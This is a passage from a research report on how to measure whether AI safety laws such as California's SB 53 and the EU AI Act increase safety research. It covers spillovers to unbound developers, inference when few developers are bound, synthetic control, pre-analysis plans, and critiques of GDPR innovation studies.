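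Laufer and colleagues proved that unless one company takes all the revenue, some weak requirement on the specialist backfires. A requirement at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway can't backfire in this way.

The four laws discussed here mainly bind creators, and the model's results are more encouraging for such laws. If a law requires only the creator to reach 0.30, the specialist still adds 0.25, so the product's safety rises to 0.55 and difference-in-differences correctly estimates a gain of 0.05. If a law requires 0.50 from the creator and 1.00 in the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without a law. But that law binds both companies, which leaves no control group.

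Backfiring is therefore mostly a concern for laws that regulate particular uses of AI but not model developers. The theoretical model probably overstates the problem for some risks, because it assumes that a developer and a company building on its model can supply the same safety. A medical software firm can't easily make up for a developer that stops testing whether its model helps people build weapons. Still, a study of such a law should measure the safety of finished products and should not use the bound companies' suppliers as controls.

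### Websites outside the reach of EU privacy law

The best evidence on the size of spillovers comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They counted the outside domains each homepage contacted when it loaded, such as those of advertising and analytics companies, and how many of these domains responded with a cookie that can identify the visitor.

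They sorted the sites by the location of their owners and audiences, which determines whether the law applies. They estimated how much each group's numbers jumped when the law took effect, allowing the trend to differ before and after.

| Website and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in outside domains with cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU website, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
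| EU website, non-EU audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU website, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU website, non-EU audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

If the GDPR caused the 2.2% fall at unbound sites, using them as controls would understate its effect. Difference-in-differences would give −7.6 − (−2.2) = −5.4 points for EU sites with EU audiences, missing nearly 30% of the effect. If something else caused the fall and affected all websites equally, subtracting it would be correct.

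Peukert and colleagues considered another possible cause, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, which broke in March 2018. Contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal, so the scandal is unlikely to explain the whole decline. But the study had no clean control group, so Peukert and colleagues avoided strong causal claims.

The fall at unbound sites was also short-lived, and by mid-November they contacted far more outside domains than just before the law. Legal uncertainty might explain this, since many owners outside the EU couldn't be sure at first whether the law covered them. AI developers near a compute threshold could behave similarly, so a study should report the spillover for each period and not just an average.

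Studies of privacy policies disagree about how widely companies extend EU protections to Americans. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found that 75% of the firms in their sample used the same policy on their American and EU-facing websites, which fits the idea that two standards cost more than one. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, found that most American online services give EU consumers more protection than American consumers. A single policy used on both websites can contain separate terms for EU consumers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

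Marotta-Wurgler and Davis also found more spillovers at firms with a physical presence in the EU, and suggest that norms spread across borders through networks of compliance staff. If so, AI companies with a European office are poor controls for a study of the AI Act, even when the Act doesn't bind them.

### Is there a Brussels effect in AI?

Before the AI Act passed, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forecast that parts of it would probably change both products and laws in other countries. The main evidence for this is a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, described in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% cited the Act, and 47% of the companies that cited it had headquarters outside the EU.

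Together, these figures mean that about 3% of the sample were companies based outside the EU that cited the Act. Many of them may have had to follow it anyway, since having a head office outside the EU does not exempt a company. The American companies were mostly technology and healthcare firms with a large European business. A company can also cite the Act without doing any safety research.

Most of the other evidence points to a weak effect on unbound developers:

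- Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that some developers on Hugging Face mention the Act only to state that it does not apply, because their model is not a general-purpose one.
- *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found GDPR terms throughout the policies of language-model companies, but only Mistral AI, which is French, referred to the AI Act.
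- CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that few countries have copied the Act.

Mok (2025) argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many governments now want their own AI models, trained on their own languages, and are less willing to adopt the EU's rules.

Developers bound by the law seem to release much the same products everywhere. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU relative to the United States. GovAI mostly attributes this to data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay. The data end before the Commission could fine anyone under the Act's rules on models, and versions released simultaneously may still have differed.

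The similarity between EU and American rules is weak evidence of a Brussels effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* argues that the rules probably developed together, because the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped shape them all. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair of an EU Code working group and co-wrote the report that informed California's law. The 10^26 threshold in the state laws comes from a 2023 American executive order.

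Whether CSIS is right matters for the estimate. Suppose unbound developers added 2 papers because the same experts advised everyone. If they would have added them without any law, and the experts influenced bound developers equally, the 2 papers belong in the baseline and the estimate of 8 is correct. If the experts learned their methods from complying with the law, the 2 papers are a spillover and the true effect is 10.

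Copying by unbound developers has probably hidden little of any effect on research so far. In the AI Safety Index data, the four comparison developers for SB 53 published an average of 0.6 safety papers a year each in early 2026. Copying can't have added more papers than they published, so it could have hidden an effect of at most 0.6 papers a year per bound developer. Hiring could bias the estimate the other way, but there is less evidence on it.

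### Using distant developers as controls

Butts's remedy is to split the unbound group into units close enough to feel the policy and units too far away to feel it, and to use only the distant ones as controls. The regression needs one more term:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{i,t} + \gamma\, N_i \times \text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

Here $N_i$ is 1 for an unbound developer close to the bound ones and 0 for every other developer. The coefficient $\beta$ is then the effect on bound developers, measured against distant ones, and $\gamma$ is the average spillover on close ones. Suppose half of the thirty unbound developers are close:

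| | If unbound developers copied | If bound developers hired their staff |
|---|---|---|
| Change at 10 bound developers | +12 | +12 |
| Change at 15 close developers | +6 | +3 |
| Change at 15 distant developers | +2 | +5 |
| Effect on bound developers, $\beta$ | 12 − 2 = 10 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Spillover on close developers, $\gamma$ | 6 − 2 = +4 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Effect on the field | 10 × 10 + 15 × 4 = 160 | 10 × 7 − 15 × 2 = 40 |

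Unbound developers still add 4 papers on average in both columns, but the split shows which case is true and gives the effect on the field.

Butts mentions supply chains and social networks as alternatives to geographic distance. For hiring, a sensible measure is how many researchers moved between an unbound developer and the bound ones. For customers' demands, it could be the share of the unbound developer's clients who also buy from a bound one. As with other measures of exposure, the data for both should come from before the law.

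The method assumes that some developers were not affected by the law at all. This is plausible if the law affects other developers only through hiring, since a laboratory in Shenzhen may lose no researchers to San Francisco. It is less plausible if developers copy each other's safety practices, because anyone can download a published framework. The assumption also fails if demand for safety researchers raises their pay everywhere.

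Distant developers may also follow different trends. Suppose that, without the law, they would have added 3 fewer papers than bound developers. Using them as the comparison group in the copying case would remove an understatement of 2 papers but introduce an overstatement of 3. Developers just under the compute threshold seemed the best comparison for SB 53 because they are similar to bound developers, but they are also the most exposed to spillovers.

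Butts describes the same dilemma in research on Empowerment Zones, poor American neighbourhoods where the federal government gave businesses incentives to locate. One study compared the zones with areas that had applied unsuccessfully, which were usually far away, and found that the programme significantly reduced poverty. Another used areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the zones also helped nearby areas.

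A study of AI mandates should therefore report results with both close and distant controls. If the two groups followed similar trends for several years before the law and diverged only afterward, a spillover is the more likely reason for any difference between the results. A researcher who uses imputation should also estimate the developer and period effects without the close developers' observations from after the law starts.

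Butts recommends using several distance bands where the data allow it, because one wide band averages affected and unaffected units together. In a simulated example, a single 60-mile band gave an estimated spillover of about 0.6, but the true spillover was at least 1 within 15 miles and zero beyond 40. With thirteen developers, even two bands would leave only a few in each.

### Measuring the spillover directly

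With so few companies, tracing each channel may be more informative than estimating $s$ by regression. Staff moves, for example, are often public. Suppose that after the law each unbound developer lost one more safety researcher a year to bound developers than it had before, and that each of those researchers had been publishing about one paper a year. Then $s$ would be near −1 and the true effect near 7. This calculation assumes that the law caused the extra moves and that the unbound developers did not replace the people they lost.

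Copying leaves traces in text, so a researcher could check whether unbound developers' new frameworks and evaluations reuse definitions, thresholds or test methods that bound developers first published under the law. The researcher could also use interviews to find out whether customers had asked for these frameworks and evaluations. This evidence would rarely give an exact number of papers, but it could show whether $s$ is more likely to be positive or negative.

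### Comparing whole research fields

Another approach is to count all safety research, whoever does it, instead of comparing developers. Papers that move from one developer to another then leave the total unchanged, and copied work adds to it. The control would be a research field that the law does not affect, such as robotics.

In the invented example, total safety output rises from 500 papers to 740. The effect on the field depends on how much it would have grown anyway:

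| Growth without the law | Effect on the field |
|---|---|
| 80 papers (16%) | 160 papers |
| 160 papers (32%) | 80 papers |
| 200 papers (40%) | 40 papers |

The comparison field would have to predict the growth of safety research closely enough to distinguish 16% from 40%. No field is likely to do that, given how abruptly safety research grew in 2024.

A more promising approach is to compare research on the catastrophic risks the state laws address, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safety research on subjects the laws do not mention. The comparison would include both companies and universities. The two groups of topics share conferences, funders and much of their growth, but they also share researchers. If a law leads someone to write a paper on cyberattacks instead of fairness, the comparison would count that switch twice, as a gain for one group and a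 loss for the other. It would therefore measure the direction of research better than the total amount of safety research.

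## Testing for an effect with few bound developers

A study of an AI mandate might cover thousands of papers but only about ten bound developers. The number of developers matters more than the number of papers, because a law binds a whole developer at once. If a developer loses its interpretability team in the month a law takes effect, dozens of papers may never appear, and counting the remaining papers more carefully won't separate the effect of the departure from the effect of the law.

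Suppose each developer publishes about 20 safety papers a year, and the change in the logarithm of that number from before the law to after it has a standard deviation of 0.5 across developers, or a variance of 0.25. If papers appear independently of each other, chance variation in the yearly counts accounts for about 0.10 of that variance, with 1/20 from the year before the law and 1/20 from the year after. The other 0.15 comes from events that affect the whole developer, such as budget cuts and mergers, so it would remain even if a hundred times as many papers removed nearly all of the chance variation.

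A regression with one row per paper can make the evidence look far stronger than it is, because the simplest standard errors treat every row as independent. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, recommend clustered standard errors, which allow observations in the same group to be correlated. The groups should be no smaller than the unit a law binds, which here is the developer. Clustering is still needed when the regression includes developer effects, because they absorb only influences that are the same for all of a developer's observations.

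### How large an effect a study could detect

If the change in log safety papers has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, the standard error of the estimate with $N_1$ bound and $N_0$ unbound developers is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_1} + \frac{1}{N_0}} = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{30}} \approx 0.18.$$

A study has 80% power if it would detect a real effect four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires a real effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance plus 0.84 for 80% power). Here that is 0.51 log points, a rise in safety papers of about two thirds.

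| Bound | Unbound | Standard deviation | Standard error | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 67% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 57% |
| 20 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.39 (a hundred times as many papers) | 0.14 | 49% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 29% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 122% |

Adding ten bound developers helps more than adding 270 unbound ones, because most of the noise comes from the smaller group. The last row roughly matches a study of SB 53 that uses the thirteen developers in the exposure table. Such a study could reliably detect the law's effect only if the law more than doubled safety output.

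Averaging over three years before and three years after the law also lowers the smallest detectable rise. It falls from 67% to 34% if the shocks last a year, but only to 55% if events such as mergers change a developer's output permanently.

In the invented example, the law raised safety output by 14%. A study with a standard error of 0.18 would detect this effect only about 11% of the time. An estimate has to reach about 43% to be significant, so any significant rise would overstate the true effect at least threefold. Reaching 80% power would take about 220 bound developers and as many unbound ones, far more than the number of companies that train frontier models.

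### Why clustered standard errors fail here

Clustered standard errors estimate the noise in the bound group from the bound developers alone. With only one bound developer, the regression fits that developer's change exactly, so the residual is zero and the estimated noise for the bound group is zero too. With 30 unbound developers and a standard deviation of 0.5 in developers' changes, the true standard error is about 0.51, but the clustered one is about 0.09.

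Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a policy with no effect and 100 unaffected units. A test that should find a false effect 5% of the time did so much more often:

| Units the policy affects | False effects found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

The problem depends on the number of bound developers, not their share of the total, so adding unbound developers does not solve it. It is milder with ten bound developers, but SB 53 binds, or probably binds, only five of the thirteen.

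A jackknife standard error, which measures how much the estimated effect changes when each developer is left out in turn, is usually more reliable. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests based on it still find too many false effects when very few units are bound. The leave-one-out estimates are worth publishing anyway, since they show whether the result depends on one developer.

### Using unbound developers to measure the noise

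Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, measure the noise in the other group instead. For a law that binds one developer, the method works like this:

1. Calculate how far each unbound developer's change strayed from the unbound average.
2. Treat these deviations as a sample of what could have happened to the bound developer without the law.
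3. Count how many are at least as large as the estimated effect.

Suppose the bound developer's log output rose by 0.9 more than the unbound average, and the changes for 2 of 30 unbound developers differed from that average by at least 0.9 in either direction. The p-value, which is the chance of an estimate at least this large if the law did nothing, is 2/30, or 0.07. With several bound developers, the researcher compares their average deviation with averages of the same number of deviations drawn at random from the unbound developers.

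The deviations also give a confidence interval. In a study of state merit scholarships, Conley and Taber estimated an effect of 0.08, and 90% of the noise lay between −0.11 and 0.09. Subtracting those limits from the estimate gives an interval from −0.01 to 0.19, which is substantially wider than the one from the standard method.

The basic method assumes that outcomes for bound and unbound developers are equally noisy. *Inference in Differences-in-Differences with Few Treated Groups and Heteroskedasticity* (Ferman and Pinto, 2015) shows that this assumption fails when groups differ in size, because averages over large groups are less noisy. The method then misses real effects if the groups affected by a policy are large, and finds false ones if they are small.

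They correct for this by estimating how noise varies with size among the unbound groups and rescaling the deviations to match. With the variances above, a developer publishing 20 papers a year has a variance of 0.15 + 2/20 = 0.25, and one publishing 5 has 0.15 + 2/5 = 0.55. The standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.74, so the researcher would multiply the smaller developer's deviation by 0.67 before comparing it with the larger one's. With raw paper counts, the adjustment would probably go the other way, because a developer with 20 papers can gain or lose more of them than one with 5.

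Ferman and Pinto's simulations suggest that this works with about 25 groups, one of them bound. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) adapts it to laws that bind developers at different times. Thirteen developers are too few to estimate how noise varies with size, so a study would need to add universities or smaller companies. Both methods also assume that the law doesn't make output more variable, as it would if it unpredictably doubled output at some developers and left it unchanged at others.

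### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap creates thousands of artificial datasets in which the law has no effect:

1. Fit the regression with the law's effect fixed at zero, and keep the residuals.
2. Flip a coin for each developer. On tails, reverse the sign of all its residuals.
3. Add the residuals back to the fitted values, re-estimate the law's effect, and divide it by its clustered standard error.
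4. Repeat about 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial results larger in size than the real one.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend this restricted version for most clustered data, but it can fail badly when few developers are bound. Fixing the effect at zero leaves any apparent effect in the bound developers' residuals. The test builds its artificial results from those residuals, so a larger real estimate also makes the artificial results spread more widely, and the real one doesn't stand out. With one bound developer, the test may almost never find an effect.

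An unrestricted version, which does not fix the effect at zero, tends to have the opposite problem. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reports simulations in which the policy always affected the largest of 50 groups. One unrestricted version found far too many false effects, while its restricted counterpart could find far too many or far too few. AI mandates also bind the largest developers, so this problem is serious for datasets with one row per paper. *Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that the known guarantees for small numbers of groups require the groups to be similar in rather restrictive ways.

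The bootstrap is a reasonable check when ten of forty developers are bound. When only four or five are bound, a large p-value from the restricted bootstrap is weak evidence that the law had no effect.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test shows how unusual the real estimate is among those calculated by pretending that the law bound other developers. The researcher keeps every developer's output the same, pretends that the law bound a different group of the same size, and recalculates the estimate, repeating this for every possible group. The p-value is the share of all the estimates, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

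The number of possible groups limits how small the p-value can be. If a law binds one developer among twelve, there are only twelve possible choices, so the p-value can never be below 1/12, or 0.083, even if that developer's output rises a hundredfold. If the law binds three among twelve, the number of groups is

$$\binom{12}{3} = \frac{12 \times 11 \times 10}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 220,$$

and the p-value can be as low as 1/220, or 0.0045. With only one bound developer, a study needs about twenty developers before it can reach 0.05 at all.

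A study can have a low minimum p-value and still have little power. With three bound developers, nine unbound ones and a standard deviation of 0.5, the smallest rise detectable with 80% power is about 150%.

Permutation tests are exact only if each group of developers was equally likely to be the bound one, which isn't true under a compute threshold. The Allen Institute for AI was less likely than OpenAI to come under SB 53. The researcher could limit the permutations to developers that the law might plausibly have bound. If eight of the twelve qualify, there are 56 possible groups and the minimum p-value rises to 0.018. The test's null hypothesis is also that the law affected no developer at all, not that its average effect was zero.

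A related test reverses the signs of the estimated effects on individual bound developers. It allows bound developers to be noisier than unbound ones, but assumes the noise is symmetric. According to Alvarez and colleagues, it needs at least six bound units to find an effect at the 5% level, so it could not find one with the five developers that SB 53 binds or probably binds.

### Synthetic control

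The methods above measure the uncertainty of a comparison already chosen. Synthetic control builds a better comparison for one or a few bound developers. It finds a weighted average of unbound developers' output that matches the bound developer's output before the law, then uses the same weights to predict what that developer's output would have been afterwards without the law. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Researchers have also applied this method to EU rules.

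| Safety papers | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound developer | 10 | 14 | 20 | 32 |
| Unbound developer A | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Unbound developer B | 16 | 22 | 32 | 40 |
| Unbound developer C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Half A, half B | 10 | 14 | 20 | 26 |

The average of A's and B's output matches the bound developer's in all three years, so the estimated effect is 32 − 26 = 6 papers. Ordinary difference-in-differences with year 3 as the baseline estimates an effect of 8, because it gives equal weight to C, whose output never grew.

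A weighted average of comparison companies can't exceed the highest value among them, which is a problem when the law binds the largest developers. In the AI Safety Index data, Anthropic had 20 safety publications in 2025, and none of the four comparison companies had more than 2.

Synthetic difference-in-differences relaxes this requirement. Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, choose weights $w_i$ that make the trends parallel, while allowing a constant gap $w_0$ between the levels:

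$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\ \sum_{t\,\text{before}} \Big(w_0 + \sum_{i\,\text{unbound}} w_i Y_{i,t} - \bar Y_{\text{bound},t}\Big)^2 + \text{a penalty for concentrated weights}.$$

They also give more weight to the pre-law periods that best predict the unbound units' later outcomes. They then estimate the effect with a difference-in-differences regression that uses both sets of weights.

The choice of method can change the estimate a lot. Arkhangelsky and colleagues re-estimated the effect of a 1989 Californian tobacco tax on yearly cigarette sales per person. Difference-in-differences gave a fall of 27.4 packs, synthetic control 19.8, and synthetic difference-in-differences 13.4. Smoking in California had not moved in parallel with the average of other states before the tax, so the difference-in-differences estimate is the least credible.

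The tax study used 19 years of data from before the tax and 38 comparison states. Both numbers need to be fairly large. With many candidate developers and only a few periods, the weights can match random fluctuations that won't continue. Quarterly data would give more periods, but the paper counts would be noisier. The weights should depend only on data from before developers began to anticipate the law.

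The AI Safety Index data fall well short of these requirements. In 2024, publications rose by an average of 3.4 at the five companies that SB 53 binds or probably binds, but by no more than 1 at any comparison company, so no weighted average of the comparison companies could produce a parallel trend. Adding universities to the comparison group would make a match more likely.

A synthetic comparison also needs its own measure of uncertainty. With only one bound developer, the bootstrap and jackknife estimates of this uncertainty are undefined, so Arkhangelsky and colleagues pretend that the policy affected randomly chosen comparison units and measure how much the resulting estimates vary. This method again assumes that all units are equally noisy.

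### Reporting a null result

With so little power, a study could easily find no significant effect even if the law worked. Suppose the estimate is 0.05 log points with a standard error of 0.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 26% fall in safety papers to a 50% rise. If bound developers would have published 28 papers each without the law, the interval runs from 7 fewer papers each to 14 more. The result would not show whether the law had a large effect, a small one or none.

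A smaller standard error would justify a stronger claim. With the same estimate and a standard error of 0.05, the interval would run from −5% to 16%. If legislators had said that a rise of less than 20% would not justify the law's cost, this result would be evidence that the law had failed by their standard. Researchers should therefore state the smallest effect worth detecting before they have any results, and report the interval as a number of papers as well as a percentage.

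Different methods often give different p-values. Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the results of every method whose assumptions are reasonable. Relying on the largest p-value protects against false positives if at least one method is valid, but it makes real effects even harder to detect. The confidence intervals from these methods also assume parallel trends, so the range of effects under unequal trends should appear beside them.

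### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher studying a mandate could defensibly choose among two comparison groups, two scales, three baseline years and two start dates, which makes 24 possible analyses. If the law had no effect and the analyses were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The analyses overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but a researcher who tries them all and reports the best one will still find false effects more often than the 5% level implies.

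A pre-analysis plan records these choices before the researcher sees the results. According to *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024), a plan protects researchers from confirmation bias and lets reviewers track later changes. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2024), in a separate work with the same title, point out that such plans are rare when researchers don't control the policy, because the policy and its outcomes usually come before the study. That is already partly true of SB 53, but the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect, so researchers can still write a plan before those outcomes exist.

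*How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019), written for clinical trials, recommends one main analysis, described in enough detail for someone else to run it. For an AI mandate, the plan should fix:

- which developers count as bound, from what date, and what happens to the doubtful cases;
- the main outcome, its scale, and how people or models will label papers;
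- the comparison group, the baseline period and any months to exclude;
- the estimator and the method for calculating p-values;
- the smallest effect worth detecting, and how the study will describe a null result;
- rules for foreseeable problems, such as a merger or a developer with no papers.

The plan should also limit how far trends may depart from parallel. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) gives the example of a study of a drug for Chagas disease. Some treated patients would have stopped testing positive for antibodies even without the drug. That study's plan could have assumed that this happens to at most 10% of them, because earlier work suggested at most 5%. A study of AI mandates could similarly commit to reporting results up to $\bar M = 2$, instead of choosing the limit after seeing where the effect disappears.

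Researchers can test the plan on older data by pretending that laws bound random sets of developers in 2021 or 2022, then checking whether the chosen method finds false effects about 5% of the time. *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* (2019) suggests using part of the data to refine the design and excluding that part from the final analysis. A study with thirteen developers has too few to exclude any, but it could set aside early years or use university papers to test its labelling rules.

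## What studies of privacy, emissions and AI rules have found

Economists have used difference-in-differences to study how privacy, carbon and employment rules affect innovation. These studies give some idea of how large an effect to expect and what can go wrong, though none of them measured AI safety research. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, is the best place to start because it made personal data, an important input to AI research, harder to use and affected some companies much more than others.

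### Did the GDPR redirect AI research?

*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) is the closest model for a study of research direction. It divides AI patent applications by how much data the technology needs. According to a critical review by Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, it classes deep learning as data-intensive, and rule-based systems, Bayesian methods, synthetic data and transfer learning (reusing a model trained for another task) as data-saving. Frey and colleagues compared applicants with more and less exposure to EU markets, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Their data cover 57 countries and 76 industries from 2010 to 2021.

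Patent applicants more exposed to GDPR filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones. Both changes were about 1%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* Among applicants based in the EU, data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and data-intensive patents fell by 1.5. EU firms' total AI patenting also fell by 1.1%.

These are small changes. Suppose the percentage points refer to shares of a company's AI patents, and an EU company would have filed 40 data-saving and 60 data-intensive patents without the law. With the law, it files about 41 data-saving and 58 data-intensive patents. Its research has shifted toward saving data, but the law has added only one data-saving patent. A mandate could likewise raise safety's share of AI research while producing very little extra safety research.

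EU-based firms drove most of the result, so it depends heavily on comparing Europe with the rest of the world. That comparison is risky for these years. In criticising a different study, Martin and von Grafenstein point out that American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated or fell. Their objection applies here too. If European companies took up deep learning more slowly because they had less money, their patents would look as though the GDPR had steered them towards data-saving methods.

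Even if the estimate is right, it shows only that one kind of regulation can redirect AI research. The GDPR made personal data harder to use, so companies had a commercial reason to look for methods that need less of it. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't make capabilities research more expensive in the same way.

The earlier study by Frey and Presidente avoids some of the problem by dropping EU companies. It covers 276,638 patenting firms in 31 countries. Among technology firms, those more exposed to European consumers had a 2.1% fall in profits, which tapered off after a year, but no fall in sales. Patenting in GDPR-related technologies sped up. This finding may be the best parallel for AI mandates, since it suggests that companies do more research when they need it to comply. For an AI developer, that research could lead to better ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

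The exposure measure would not work for AI developers, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have identical scores. Frey and Presidente calculated the share of consumer sales going to the EU for each industry in each country, then gave every firm in that industry and country the same score. They also don't necessarily interpret their estimates as causal, because exposure could be correlated with other factors they did not observe.

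### Fewer AI patents, or no change

In *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) estimated that the GDPR reduced AI patents in EU countries by 10.8% a year, the largest estimated effect on AI patenting. They counted AI patents in American data for 48 countries between 2000 and 2019, and compared EU members with countries that had weaker privacy laws.

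That figure is a coefficient of −0.108 from a regression on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a fall of 10.2%. The difference is small here but matters for larger coefficients. Yoon and colleagues also report that countries with low scores for "indulgence", a survey measure of how freely a culture lets people enjoy themselves, produced about 103% fewer AI patents, which is impossible because a fall can't exceed 100%. The coefficient was −1.029, which means a fall of about 64%.

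Yoon and colleagues' choice of start date is a bigger problem. They treat the GDPR as starting in 2011, when the EU's data protection supervisor set out a plan for reform and, in their view, inventors began to prepare. But the European Commission proposed the law in 2012 and it applied only from 2018, so seven of the study's nine "after" years ended before any company had to comply.

Anticipation could explain an effect that early, but so could deep learning, which took off in 2012 and greatly helped American technology companies. Yoon and colleagues found no significant difference in trends between 2003 and 2010, but a flat gap in those years can't rule out a new shock in 2012. They also report that the result holds with 2016 or 2018 as the start date, but if the gap between American and European patenting widened steadily after 2011, almost any later start date would show an "effect".

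Two modelling choices add to the doubt. The main regression has separate constants for regions but not for countries, although Yoon and colleagues ran a version with country effects as a check. The main regression also controls for each country's accumulated AI patents. If the GDPR reduced patents in 2014, it also reduced the accumulated total in 2015, so controlling for that total removes part of the GDPR's estimated effect. A study of AI mandates would make the same mistake if it controlled for the size of a developer's safety staff after the law began.

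A student thesis, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel between 2011 and 2021, and found no significant effect on the number of AI patents and no significant shift towards data-saving technologies. Rydfors argues that this challenges the view of the GDPR as a barrier to innovation.

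The thesis is a weak challenge to the estimates from Frey and colleagues because it compares only five countries. There are ten ways to choose three countries out of five, so a permutation test that treated each country as one unit could not produce a p-value below 0.10. The thesis could easily have missed a fall of 1%, and perhaps one of 10%, so its null result is compatible with those estimates.

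### New products and drug research

*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) compared firms within Germany, which avoids the problem of American companies pulling ahead. But the GDPR applies to practically every German firm, leaving almost no unregulated firms for comparison. The study therefore used a survey that asked managers whether data protection rules had affected their innovation. About 36% of firms answered yes, and most of these described the effect as negative. All the firms that answered yes formed the affected group. Those that answered no formed the comparison group, weighted to resemble the affected firms in size, age, industry and other traits.

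The data cover 6,190 firms between 2011 and 2020. After the GDPR began to apply, the share of sales from incremental innovations (products new to the firm but not to its market) rose by 1.8 percentage points at affected firms. The share from radical innovations, which were new to the market, fell by 0.9 points, a large relative fall because they made up only about 2% of these firms' sales. Total innovation output did not change significantly.

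Blind and colleagues think that firms had to reorganise their data, found ways to improve existing products as they did so, and had less capacity left for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms may have altered their products to comply with the law and then counted them as innovations. Even the firms that described the GDPR as an obstacle had higher sales from incremental innovation, so they apparently didn't value these innovations much. An AI developer could similarly edit its existing evaluations to fit the statute and count them as new safety research.

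The main weakness of the study by Blind and colleagues is how it defines the affected group. A manager whose big product failed in 2018 may be more likely to blame data protection rules than one whose product succeeded. That blame would put the firm in the affected group, and the researchers would mistake the failure for an effect of the law. They found no significant differences in earlier trends, but that check can't detect a failure in 2018. Researchers studying SB 53 should therefore not decide which developers were exposed by asking them whether the law affected their safety research.

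The most dramatic estimate comes from *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025), which followed 390 pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies between 2013 and 2023. The affected companies were headquartered in Europe, Japan or South Korea, which adopted strict privacy laws at different times. About 90% of the comparison companies were American. Four years after a law took effect, research spending at affected companies was about 39% lower than it would otherwise have been. The fall was larger at small and medium-sized companies and at those with no foreign affiliates. Industries that rely less on personal data showed no comparable fall.

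Privacy law plausibly matters more here than elsewhere, since drug companies need patients' data for clinical trials. Still, 39% is hard to reconcile with the industry totals that Koski also reports. Pharmaceutical research spending grew from €27.9 billion to €47.0 billion in Europe between 2010 and 2022, and from €38.6 billion to €71.5 billion in the United States. If European spending had grown at the American rate, it would have reached €51.7 billion, so the total shortfall by 2022 was about 9%.

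Part of the explanation is that the regression uses logarithms and weights small biotechnology companies the same as giant ones, so a law could cut spending sharply at dozens of small companies and barely change the industry total. The industry totals also record where the research took place, while Koski's data record where the company has its headquarters. The pandemic is another possible explanation. The fourth year after the GDPR took effect was 2022, and if vaccine research and a boom in biotechnology funding had raised American budgets more than European ones, the estimate would include that difference. The comparison with other industries can't rule this out, because the pandemic affected drug companies most.

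### Why the GDPR studies disagree

| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | Patent applicants more exposed to EU markets | Less exposed applicants | Type of AI patent | For EU-based applicants, +1.6 points data-saving and −1.5 data-intensive |
| Yoon and colleagues | EU countries, from 2011 | Countries with weaker privacy laws | Number of AI patents | −10.8% |
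| Rydfors | Sweden, Germany, Netherlands | Canada, Israel | Number and type of AI patents | No significant effect |
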